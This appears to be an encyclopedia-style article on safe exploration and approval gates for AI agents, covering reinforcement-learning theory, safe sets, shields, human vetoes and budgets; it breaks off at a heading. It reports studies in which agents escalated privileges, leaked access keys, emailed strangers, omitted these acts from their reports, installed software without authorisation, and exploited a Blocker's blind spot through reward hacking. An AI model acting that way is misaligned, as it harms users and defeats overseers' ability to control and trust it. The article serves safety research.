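# Requiring approval before an AI agent explores

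## Why exploration is risky and what it means to require approval for it

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as moves in a game, movements of a robot arm or commands on a computer. It explores when it takes an action whose consequences it cannot yet predict well, either to learn from the result or to get past an obstacle. A learning agent usually has to explore, because an agent that only repeats what it knows never finds anything better. But some exploratory actions do damage that nobody can undo. Requiring approval means that an overseer, which may be a person, a program or another model, reviews such an action before the agent takes it, then allows it, refuses it or takes over. A familiar example is the permission prompt in software agents, where the user allows or refuses a single command.

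### Learning by trial

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The rule by which it picks is its policy. For a cleaning robot, the state might be the layout of a room and the position of the dirt, and the reward a point for every clean square metre. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

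$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the value $V$ of a policy is the return it brings on average.

Nobody tells the agent in advance which actions pay. Suppose the robot has two ways of mopping, and the better one goes badly the first time through sheer bad luck. A robot that always picks the method with the best record so far will drop it and never discover the mistake. So it has to spend some steps on exploring, and each of those steps may cost reward that the familiar method would have earned. Researchers call the total cost regret: the gap between what the agent achieved and what a reference policy would have achieved. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) gives the usual form over $T$ rounds, with $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\pi_t$ for the one the agent uses in round $t$:

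$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t) \right)$$

Theorists count a problem as learnable if regret grows more slowly than $T$, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent keeps losing at the same average rate.

The simplest way to explore is at random. An "epsilon-greedy" agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and, with some small probability, any action at all. A more efficient family of methods relies on optimism. The agent treats an action it knows little about as if it were good, tries it, and corrects the estimate afterwards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the formula for repeated choices among a few actions. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest score

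$$\hat{\mu}(a) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(a)}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}(a)$ is the average reward from that action so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$, an action with an average of 0.6 over 100 tries scores 0.7. An action with an average of only 0.3 over 4 tries scores 0.8, so the agent picks that one. An action it has never tried has an unlimited bonus and gets its turn before either.

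The bonus depends only on the count, so it is the same for an untried mop stroke as for pushing the wet mop into an electrical socket. The mop example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five research problems about accidents. One of them, "safe exploration", is to keep exploratory actions from having bad or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh what the agent learns. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that random and optimistic methods make no attempt at this, and that cleverer methods, which pursue one exploratory plan over many steps, could do more harm because following a bad plan consistently takes the agent further than acting at random. A little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid danger. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.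 Designers can write some of that knowledge in by hand, for example by making a robot helicopter climb automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.

The strong guarantees of optimistic methods tend to obscure the danger of exploration because they usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Such an environment is called "ergodic", meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other. This assumption is reasonable for a video game with a restart button, but not for a road, where a car cannot undo a crash. An error that no later action can repair is a catastrophe. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* still lists exploration that is safe, stable and efficient all at once as an open problem.

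### Heaven or Hell

If we don't assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, learning runs into what Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, 2025). An agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent gets no data about either until it has made a choice it can't reverse.

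A smarter agent would do no better. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, action A leads to Heaven, which gives 1 point per step, and action B leads to Hell, which gives none. In the second, the actions are swapped. The worlds look identical before the first move, so the agent must pick A with the same probability $p$ in both. Over $T$ steps, it loses an average of $(1-p)T$ points in the first world and $pT$ in the second. These losses add up to $T$, so under any policy the agent loses at least $T/2$ in one of the worlds, and its regret grows in proportion to time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has an example of this kind, which it credits to work by Marcus Hutter from 2005. Adding a safe third action doesn't help much. If standing still gives half a point per step, an agent that stands still forever gets half a point less per step than one that goes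 to Heaven.

The agent cannot resolve this dilemma on its own. Plaut and colleagues group the known solutions by what they assume. Most theory assumes that errors are recoverable, for instance because someone resets the agent from time to time. A smaller body of work gives the agent knowledge in advance, such as a policy known to be safe. The rarest approach lets the agent ask for help while it acts. Requiring approval for exploration also relies on outside knowledge, so it can only help if the overseer knows something about the untried action that the agent does not.

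Plaut and colleagues also measure regret differently, by comparing the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state. A mentor is an overseer that shows the agent the right action or takes that action itself. The agent can then have no regret even if it misses a Heaven that the mentor never found either.

### The agent that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even a weaker goal, asymptotic optimality, dooms the agent. An agent meets this goal if it eventually does as well as anyone could from wherever it has ended up, whatever mistakes it made earlier. Even an agent in Hell meets it automatically, because every policy does equally badly there.

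Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts forever without resets, receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and may face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent is "strongly" asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its own value and the best possible value from its current situation shrinks to zero with probability 1. (The "weak" version requires this only of the average gap, and a slightly weaker theorem covers it.) The theorem says that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, which means roughly that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation,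 reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer harm itself.

The proof rests on a lemma named "Try Everything", which says that if a kind of situation keeps coming up, an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action in it, without limit. Suppose instead that the agent tries one course of action ten times and then never again. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one exactly, except that the eleventh try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. It therefore never gets the reward in the second environment and is not asymptotically optimal there, although the guarantee covers every environment. The same reasoning rules out stopping after any other finite number of tries. If each try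 destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, that is below 1 percent after 500 tries.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", which is that the agent never settles permanently into near-maximal reward. The assumption is needed because an agent that did could in principle stop exploring. The asymptotically optimal agents known when Cohen and colleagues wrote would keep exploring even then. One of them uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly picks a hypothesis about the world, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this agent meets the weak standard.

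For people who build real agents, the theorem has two limits. It sets no time for the agent's destruction, which could come tomorrow or in a billion years, and it applies only to agents with the universal guarantee. An agent without that guarantee can stop exploring, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the date never comes. At first, trying the second action is worthwhile, because it has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth less than 0.46, so a sensible agent gives up, though it may miss the higher reward.

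Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration is a fundamental problem that will not fade as AI advances. They are right about agents that can rule nothing out beforehand. Most practical agents can rule out a good deal, as with the tiger, and their designers never promised optimality in every conceivable world. The theorem shows that no exploration schedule can guarantee both that kind of optimality and safety. Cohen and colleagues gave up the guarantee of optimality and proposed an agent that leaves its exploratory moves to a trusted mentor.

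### How language-model agents explore

The same terms apply to a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the model itself. In an agent, a surrounding program executes some of that text as commands, such as opening a web page or editing a file. Commands are a more useful unit than tokens for assessing risk, because a token does no harm until something executes it.

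Some of this exploration is deliberate probing. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed models in three simulated text worlds, based on housework, science experiments and crafting, with no task except to look around for up to 100 steps. They then counted how many prepared checkpoints, such as locations, objects and hidden rules, each model had discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5 percent on average, GPT-4.1 49.3 percent, and three small open models between 22 and 31 percent. The researchers gave notes from the exploration to a small model that had to carry out tasks in the same worlds. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from the small open models lowered it slightly. An agent that an approval gate stops from probing therefore loses useful information and acts on guesses from its training instead. However, the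 simulated worlds contained nothing valuable to break, so the study measured only the benefit of exploration.

The other kind is improvisation, in which a command fails and the agent looks for a way around the failure. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated ordinary errors: a missing file, a web page that returns "404 not found", or denied permission. In 64.9 percent of 2,000 such runs, the agent did at least one thing graded as medium or high severity, such as searching through unrelated files, raising its own privileges or emailing strangers. The agents left about half of these acts out of their final reports. One agent that could not open a protected file searched the machine until it found that it had administrator rights, then printed the system's whole environment, including the file's secret and the researchers' access key for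 OpenAI's models.

A language model graded the runs, and experts agreed with its labels for the type of behaviour 96.5 percent of the time. In 406 successful runs without an error, it flagged one act of medium severity and none of high severity, so the tasks themselves or an overly strict grader are unlikely to explain the unsafe acts in other runs. Jha and colleagues also found that runs with unsafe acts took more steps than other runs with errors, which they interpret as a link between exploration and harm. That evidence is weaker, because a longer run has more chances for an unsafe act, whatever the cause. For three of the five agent systems, the researchers allowed full access to files and the command line, arguing that many users do the same, so those results come close to showing what happens when no approval is required.

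### Training and deployment

During training, a model improves by exploring. It samples varied answers, and trainers may add rewards for variety or novelty. The attempts that score well change the model's weights, so a trick that worked by luck can become regular behaviour. According to *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), such training mostly samples and refines behaviour that the original model already supports. Bad trials usually happen in a sandbox, a closed environment that engineers can wipe and restart.

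In deployment, an agent's weights typically stay fixed and it tries things to complete its current task, but its actions affect real files and accounts. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that took the word "continue" as permission to install software. It first installed inside one project, then across the whole system, and then attempted administrator operations, without rechecking its authorisation at any stage. A person noticed and stopped it after 12 minutes. A later review found 107 unauthorised directories of add-on skills and a corrupted registry. Plaut and colleagues argue that even if developers tried to get all the dangerous learning done in the laboratory beforehand, a sufficiently general agent would still meet situations in deployment that nobody had prepared it for.

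An experiment with a live internet connection can also affect the outside world, just as a deployment can. While Jha and colleagues were setting up their experiments, an agent got a simulated 404 error on a researcher's website. It guessed other addresses, found the researcher's public code and read every text file in it. One file held a safety benchmark that included requests for bioweapon instructions. The agent's OpenAI account ended up blocked, and the incident eventually reached campus security.

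### The parts of a gate

The gate is the point at which an exploratory action waits for the overseer's decision. A full description of a gate specifies the trigger, the overseer, the exploration budget, the fallback, and what the agent learns from the decision.

A software agent that writes a shop's monthly sales report could face a small-scale version of Heaven or Hell. Suppose its script fails because the sales table is out of date. On the server, the agent finds an undocumented command, "resync", which might refresh the table or overwrite it with an old copy.

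The trigger is the test that decides whether an action must go to the gate. Here, any command that isn't on a list of forty familiar ones has to wait for approval. This rule stops "resync", but it also stops many harmless commands. A finer trigger could use the agent's own estimate of the risk, but that estimate may be unreliable because the agent explores when it doesn't know enough about an action. Amodei and colleagues called this a key challenge for human oversight, since people cannot check every trial, or check them fast enough, and so depend on the agent to judge well which ones are risky.

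The overseer is the database administrator, who receives a query with the command and the agent's reason for wanting to run it. The administrator knows that "resync" restores last night's backup, which would erase today's orders. A deputy who had never heard of the command could approve it, but that approval would add no information.

The exploration budget is a fixed limit on loss, risk or trials. Suppose the administrator refuses to run "resync" on the real table but allows a test on a copy. The shop permits five such tests per task, so four remain after this one. The budget also limits the damage from mistaken approvals.

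The fallback is what the agent does when the overseer refuses or doesn't answer. After ten minutes of silence, the agent leaves the table alone and writes the report from last week's figures, noting their date. A safe fallback is easy to find for a sales report, but a robot holding a heavy box cannot safely just let go. Amodei and colleagues listed finding safe things to do while waiting as another challenge.

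After the administrator refuses, the agent may store the refusal as a fact about "resync", so it doesn't have to ask again. It may instead store nothing and ask again next month. Or, if its training counts a refusal as a loss of reward, it may learn to avoid the administrator and restore the old backup with the ordinary copy command, which is on the list.

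## Safe sets, shields and human vetoes that block dangerous trials

An overseer has to judge an action before the agent tries it. The database administrator in the sales-report example could do so because "resync" was new only to the agent. Often the action is new to everyone, and the overseer needs another basis for the decision. Researchers have built approval gates that rely on the results of similar actions, a formal model of the environment, or a person who watches every step.

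### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an exploration policy as safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy can bring it home with at least a chosen probability, called the "safety level". At a safety level of 0.98, the agent may fail to get home in at most one recall out of fifty. The definition formalizes the habit of a novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down and tries again a little higher, always keeping it low enough to land safely if switched off.

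The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose a room has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A way home exists, but entering the room isn't safe because the agent can't tell which exit to take. Moldovan and Abbeel use a small example like this to reject definitions of safety that require only that some way back exists.

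They also reject sorting actions into safe and unsafe, because the danger can depend on how often the agent repeats an action. If a manoeuvre wrecks a robot one time in fifty, doing it once meets a safety level of 0.98, but the robot has only a 13 percent chance of surviving a hundred attempts. A gate that checks actions one at a time and keeps no count would approve all hundred.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced the true probability of return with a lower bound that can be computed in seconds. The bound is cautious, and in a simple grid test it put the risk at about twice its true value.

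They then simulated a rover on a height map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater was easy to enter and hard to leave. The score measured how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps. An ordinary exploring agent soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. Requiring a guaranteed return made exploration impossible, but the rover scored 7,680 with a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 with 0.90 and 35,975 with 0.70.

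The constraint helped the rover learn, at least on this map, because a stranded rover learns nothing more. But most of the gain came from loosening the constraint. With the required probability of return set at 0.70, the rover learned almost five times as much as it did at 0.98, but it was permitted a 30 percent chance of never returning. The rover's owner, not the algorithm, decides how much of that risk to accept.

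### Approving the neighbours of what already works

Physicians looking for a new therapy often start with something close to one that patients already tolerate. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) applies this principle in an algorithm called SafeOpt. The problem is simpler than the rover's because each trial is a fresh choice of setting and no trial can strand the agent. Every setting $x$ has an unknown score, and a trial is safe if its score is at least a limit $h$.

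The user supplies a "seed" of settings that are certainly safe, and a number $L$, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant. If $\ell(x)$ is the lowest score that $x$ could plausibly have, given the measurements so far, SafeOpt approves a new setting $x'$ at distance $d(x, x')$ when

$$\ell(x) - L \cdot d(x, x') \ge h$$

For example, a machine might have a dial set to 10, where the machine scores at least 5. The lowest safe score is 3, and the engineers believe that the score changes by at most 1 per unit on the dial. Two units away, the score can't be lower than $5 - 1 \times 2 = 3$, so SafeOpt approves every position from 8 to 12. If measurement error meant the score at 10 could be as low as 4.5, the approved range would shrink to 1.5 units on each side.

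Researchers call the approved range the safe set, and it grows with each good result. If position 12 scores 4.5, positions up to 13.5 become available. Among the settings that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt tries the one it is most uncertain about. The safe set stops growing where the score falls to the limit. If positions 15 to 18 are dangerous and position 20 is excellent, the agent will never reach position 20, and Sui and colleagues state that no safe algorithm with the same information could. They prove that, with a probability as high as the user likes, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and comes close to the best one it can safely reach.

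All of this depends on $L$. Suppose the true rate is 2 instead of 1. The lowest possible scores at the approved positions are then quite different:

| Dial position | Lowest score at a rate of 1 | Lowest score at a rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 4 | 3 |
| 11.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 |

Only positions within 1 unit should be approved, and those between 1 and 2 units away may be unsafe. The algorithm will probably try an unsafe one, because it tends to choose uncertain settings. According to *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), a study that adapted SafeOpt to tune the controllers of small drones, the most uncertain settings usually lie on the edge of the safe set. An error in $L$ is most harmful there.

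The user can't easily measure the rate first, either, because estimating it takes trials that already have to be safe (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*). *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 algorithms, lists how to estimate an unknown rate and an unknown safety limit as an open question. The drone study avoided the question by dropping $L$ and trusting the statistical model alone, so its safety depended entirely on that model.

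The model is a Gaussian process, which gives every setting an estimated score and a standard deviation that is larger farther from the measurements. The lower bound $\ell$ is the estimate minus $\beta$ standard deviations. Theory prescribes a value for $\beta$, but Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that used it. Programmers have instead set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4. The prescribed margins tend to be so wide that the algorithm may approve nothing new, and they depend on a measure of the unknown function's complexity that users can hardly derive from practical knowledge.

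Fiedler and colleagues tested this shortcut by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function. In 2,862 runs it tried at least one unsafe setting. They had given it a valid $L$, 10 percent above the steepest slope they measured, so the statistical margins caused the failures. A single function can't establish a typical failure rate. In a companion test with 100 functions and $\beta$ at 2, the margins failed for 27 percent of the data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. This spread means the margins nearly always failed for some functions and hardly ever for others, and a user can't tell beforehand which kind of function a real machine has. Fiedler and colleagues then proposed a variant that needs a correct $L$ but not the measure of complexity.

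The original tests of SafeOpt looked better, but they used existing data and so put nobody at risk. One used film ratings from a database and treated any film with a below-average rating as an unsafe recommendation. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user loved, SafeOpt suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had liked. Within four suggestions, an algorithm without the safety rule had picked *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had not liked. The other test used recordings of how the muscles of rats with spinal injuries responded to electrical stimulation. SafeOpt seldom chose a film or a stimulation below the limit.

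For an agent that moves around, the neighbour rule has to be combined with a check that the agent can return safely. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, did this with an algorithm called SafeMDP, which lets the agent enter a new state only if the state passes the safety test, the agent can reach it safely, and a safe path leads back. They tested it on a small piece of the Martian terrain that Moldovan and Abbeel had used. Within 525 measurements, the simulated rover explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach and attempted no slope that was too steep. Without the return check, the rover soon reached a place with no safe exit, and without the slope check, it crossed the crater rim and attempted an unsafe move.

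SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows exactly where each move will take it and is uncertain only about whether the destination is safe. Its safety theorem applies to the entire run. In the rover test, though, Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 because the prescribed value made the rover too cautious, so they aimed for safety at each step separately. As with the hundred manoeuvres, small risks that are acceptable one by one can add up.

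Safe sets also need a sensible measure of distance between actions. Dial positions and places on a map have one, but it is hard to say what it would be for a software agent's commands. The commands to delete the folders "data1" and "data2" differ by a single character, but one of the folders may hold the company's accounts.

### Shields built from a model

A gate doesn't need distances if somebody can describe how the environment behaves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) had engineers write a rule that must never be broken, in a formal language for statements about time, and a coarse model of everything the environment might do in response to each action. A program uses the rule and the model to compute a "shield", which removes any action that could lead to breaking the rule.

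The program treats the task as a game against the environment, which may make the worst move the model allows. It computes every situation from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, even against such moves. The shield allows every action that keeps the agent in those situations and blocks the rest, so it can intervene early. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and a check that looked only one step ahead would detect the danger too late.

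Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear on the valve, each setting has to last at least three seconds. An agent learns when to open the valve to minimise the heater's energy use. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in over three seconds and the level must stay below 100. The computation took less than a second.

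The engineers had to know the flow limits, but not how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The agent learns that by trial, exploring freely wherever it doesn't risk breaking the rule. The shield's guarantee covers only environments that fit its model. If a faulty valve let in 4 litres per second, the shield would still allow the agent to open it at 93 litres, and three seconds later the water would reach 105 litres, more than the 100-litre tank can hold. In the mathematical construction, an observation that contradicts the model puts the shield into a "paradise state", where every action counts as safe.

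Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable because, if the safe actions vary with the situation, the shield needs information about which actions are safe in each one. An engineer can write such a model for a tank, but it is much harder to be sure that a model of a city street or a company's file server includes every possible response.

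A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden choice with a safe one afterwards. If the shield replaces actions, the designers must decide whether to penalize the agent for the action it proposed or give it the reward that the substitute earned. An agent that receives the substitute's reward has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Penalties don't guarantee that the trained agent will stop either, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

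The experiments covered two small grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the tank. No shielded agent broke its rule, and most learned faster than agents without a shield. Penalties sometimes hurt performance. In the larger grid world, the only agent that found the best route received no penalties and could give the shield three actions in order of preference, from which the shield took the first safe one.

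*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper on robots, examines ATACOM, a safety layer that corrects a robot's movements so that they respect known constraints. The layer is effective and takes little compute, but it hampers exploration and slows learning, most of all in the first rounds of training. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a shield in a grid world removes only a few obviously bad moves and saves the agent the time it would have spent crashing. A robot arm moves continuously, so a correction may interfere with almost everything an untrained policy tries.

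Some roboticists now use less elaborate safeguards. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shields and similar filters protect the hardware well but often need special equipment and coordination among several robots. Its system uses simple geometric rules instead. When the robot stops making progress, the system replays part of a successful human demonstration to get it going again, and no person has to supervise the trials. Like a shield, such rules encode someone's prior knowledge of what can go wrong, but they come without a proof of safety.

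### A person with a veto

A person may be able to recognise danger on sight even when nobody can write the model. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested how well this works, using a scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning. A person watches the agent and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocks it, a safe action replaces it, and the agent receives a penalty. The computer stores every decision and, after a few hours, trains a classifier called the "Blocker" to imitate them. The Blocker then permanently replaces the person.

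The experiments used three Atari games. Nothing in a video game does permanent damage, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in *Space Invaders*, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in *Road Runner*, it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote. They deliberately picked events that a player can avert at the last moment. A person needs no skill at *Pong* to notice that the paddle is too low. This kind of veto would come too late to prevent the many real accidents that begin with a much earlier mistake.

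Two of the researchers watched the agent play for about four and a half hours per game at reduced speed. The Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. The researchers wanted its false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it let through, to be as close to zero as possible. They started with a Blocker that stopped almost anything suspicious and relaxed it until the agent could learn the game. They accepted a fair number of false positives, which are harmless actions that get blocked.

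Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker overseeing them, they caused none in *Pong* and *Space Invaders* and still played well. In *Road Runner* the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still leaves about 100 deaths per million frames.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a huge penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them. The *Pong* results suggest why. An agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker's supervision still attempted a catastrophe about once in a hundred episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off both further learning and the randomness in its choices, but became more frequent when they switched off only the randomness.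 The likely explanation is "catastrophic forgetting". Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it gets no more reminders of how bad the zone is, and new training overwrites the old lesson. At times the probability it gave to a catastrophic action rose from one in a billion to three in ten. Good behavior is therefore not enough reason to remove the block from an agent that is still learning.

### How an agent got past the Blocker

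In *Road Runner*, an agent that dies at exactly the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. Agents often discover this and kill themselves for the score. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not want. The loophole made the Blocker's task much harder.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of the trick, and deaths were rare for the first 16 million frames. The death rate then climbed almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Videos showed the agent moving along the top edge of the screen into the upper right corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looked different from its training examples.

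The agent didn't need to know anything about the Blocker to achieve this. By chance, it tried many ways of dying. It was penalised for those the Blocker recognised and earned points for the one the Blocker missed. Because training reinforced whatever earned points, exploration became a search for the Blocker's mistakes.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the 0.0001 reported above. A few human labelling errors had a large effect, and the researchers could fix them only because in a game someone can study the deaths afterwards.

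In *Pong*, the Blocker held up even against an agent that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Violations of a rule such as "keep the paddle off the bottom" vary little, whereas an agent can meet a Coyote in many ways. This suggests that a learned gate can withstand an agent with an incentive to get past it if the forbidden events all look alike, but most dangers that call for human judgement do not. Whether a learned gate can hold up also matters for software agents, where classifiers have begun to replace users at permission prompts.

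### The labour of watching

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time $C$ that a person has to spend:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here $t$ is the time the person needs per observation, $N$ the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ the number of observations per attempt. In *Pong* these values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, for a total of a little over four hours.

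The total was low because the untrained agent constantly entered the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already avoided the zone this well would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames just to see all the ledges. Watching that many would take a person at least a year.

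The better an agent behaves, the longer a person must wait for the rare bad actions that the Blocker needs to learn from. Agents that learn from fewer trials shorten the wait by reaching new parts of a game sooner, but they can also lengthen it by learning sooner to avoid catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues suggest remedies including agents that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, and systems that call a person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar situations. Such a system would save much labour, but its trigger would have to be as reliable as the person, because nobody would be watching if it missed a new kind of catastrophe.

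Human takeover has become a common way to train real robots. In HIL-SERL, for example, an operator steps in when the robot goes wrong, and the system saves the correction as training data. The operator still has to watch, decide when to intervene and find the right movement. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives these tasks to a second learning program, which also decides when to return control to the robot's policy. Unlike the Atari Blocker, this program keeps learning alongside the policy it supervises, so it can adjust as the robot's behaviour changes. It also makes mistakes while it is still learning, and the system keeps human takeover as a backstop.

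### Models that the agent learns itself

If engineers can't supply a model of the environment, the agent may be able to learn a "world model", a program that predicts from past experience what will follow each action. The agent can then test an action inside the model and avoid taking it for real if the predicted outcome is bad. Saunders and colleagues already saw this as a way to learn about catastrophes without causing any, much as chemists know to avoid certain substances that nobody has ever been exposed to.

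But such a model, like the agent's own estimates of risk, is usually least reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that methods with theoretical safety guarantees rely heavily on accurate models of the system. One way to handle errors is to stop relying on the model when it performs badly. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) have the agent switch between planning with the world model and following its trained policy. The agent takes a planned action only if it looks both safer and more rewarding than the policy's action. In simulated control tasks, this did considerably better than methods without the switch. Because the agent falls back on the policy when it rejects a plan, the gate's effectiveness depends on how safe the policy is.

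Other work avoids real trials almost entirely. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that, with high probability, keeps the policy within its safety constraints throughout training, provided that the first policy was safe. If it wasn't, violations fall to the same low level over time. The trained policies controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and steered a small Crazyflie drone between waypoints without collisions. Both robots used policies trained only in simulation, so they did no exploring in the real world. The result shows that safe behaviour can carry over from simulation to reality in these tasks, but not whether a real robot could have learned it by trial without an accident. Many related methods limit the expected total of unsafe steps instead of checking each one, which amounts to an exploration budget.

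Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) report exploration on real hardware in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent draws a limited number of models of how the robot moves, all consistent with the data so far, and requires its behaviour to respect the safety limits in every one. For example, if a robot must stop within a metre, a movement may go ahead when five models predict stopping distances between 0.6 and 0.9 metres, but not if one of them predicts 1.1 metres. As more data brings the models closer together, the range of permitted movements can grow.

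The method does for motion roughly what SafeOpt does for dial settings, but it uses the agent's own uncertainty instead of a fixed rate of change. Vignola and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe during learning with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of trials. It explored safely and efficiently in simulation and on real robots, and the method also works with groups of neural networks in tasks with many variables. The proof assumes that the environment is regular enough. A handful of sampled models also only approximates the worst case, which nobody can compute exactly. If none of the five models allows for a wet floor, all five can give the same wrong answer of 0.8 metres.

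## Budgets that limit how much an agent may explore

An overseer can approve a quantity of exploration in advance instead of judging every trial. The agent decides how to use this budget, and the gate only has to keep count. The count matters because small risks add up. If a manoeuvre wrecks a robot one time in fifty, an owner who accepts a total risk of 10 percent can allow five attempts, but not six. A budget can also limit how often an agent queries a mentor, or how many refusals a coding agent may receive before it has to stop, but most of the theory concerns budgets for lost reward.

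### Exploring on the surplus

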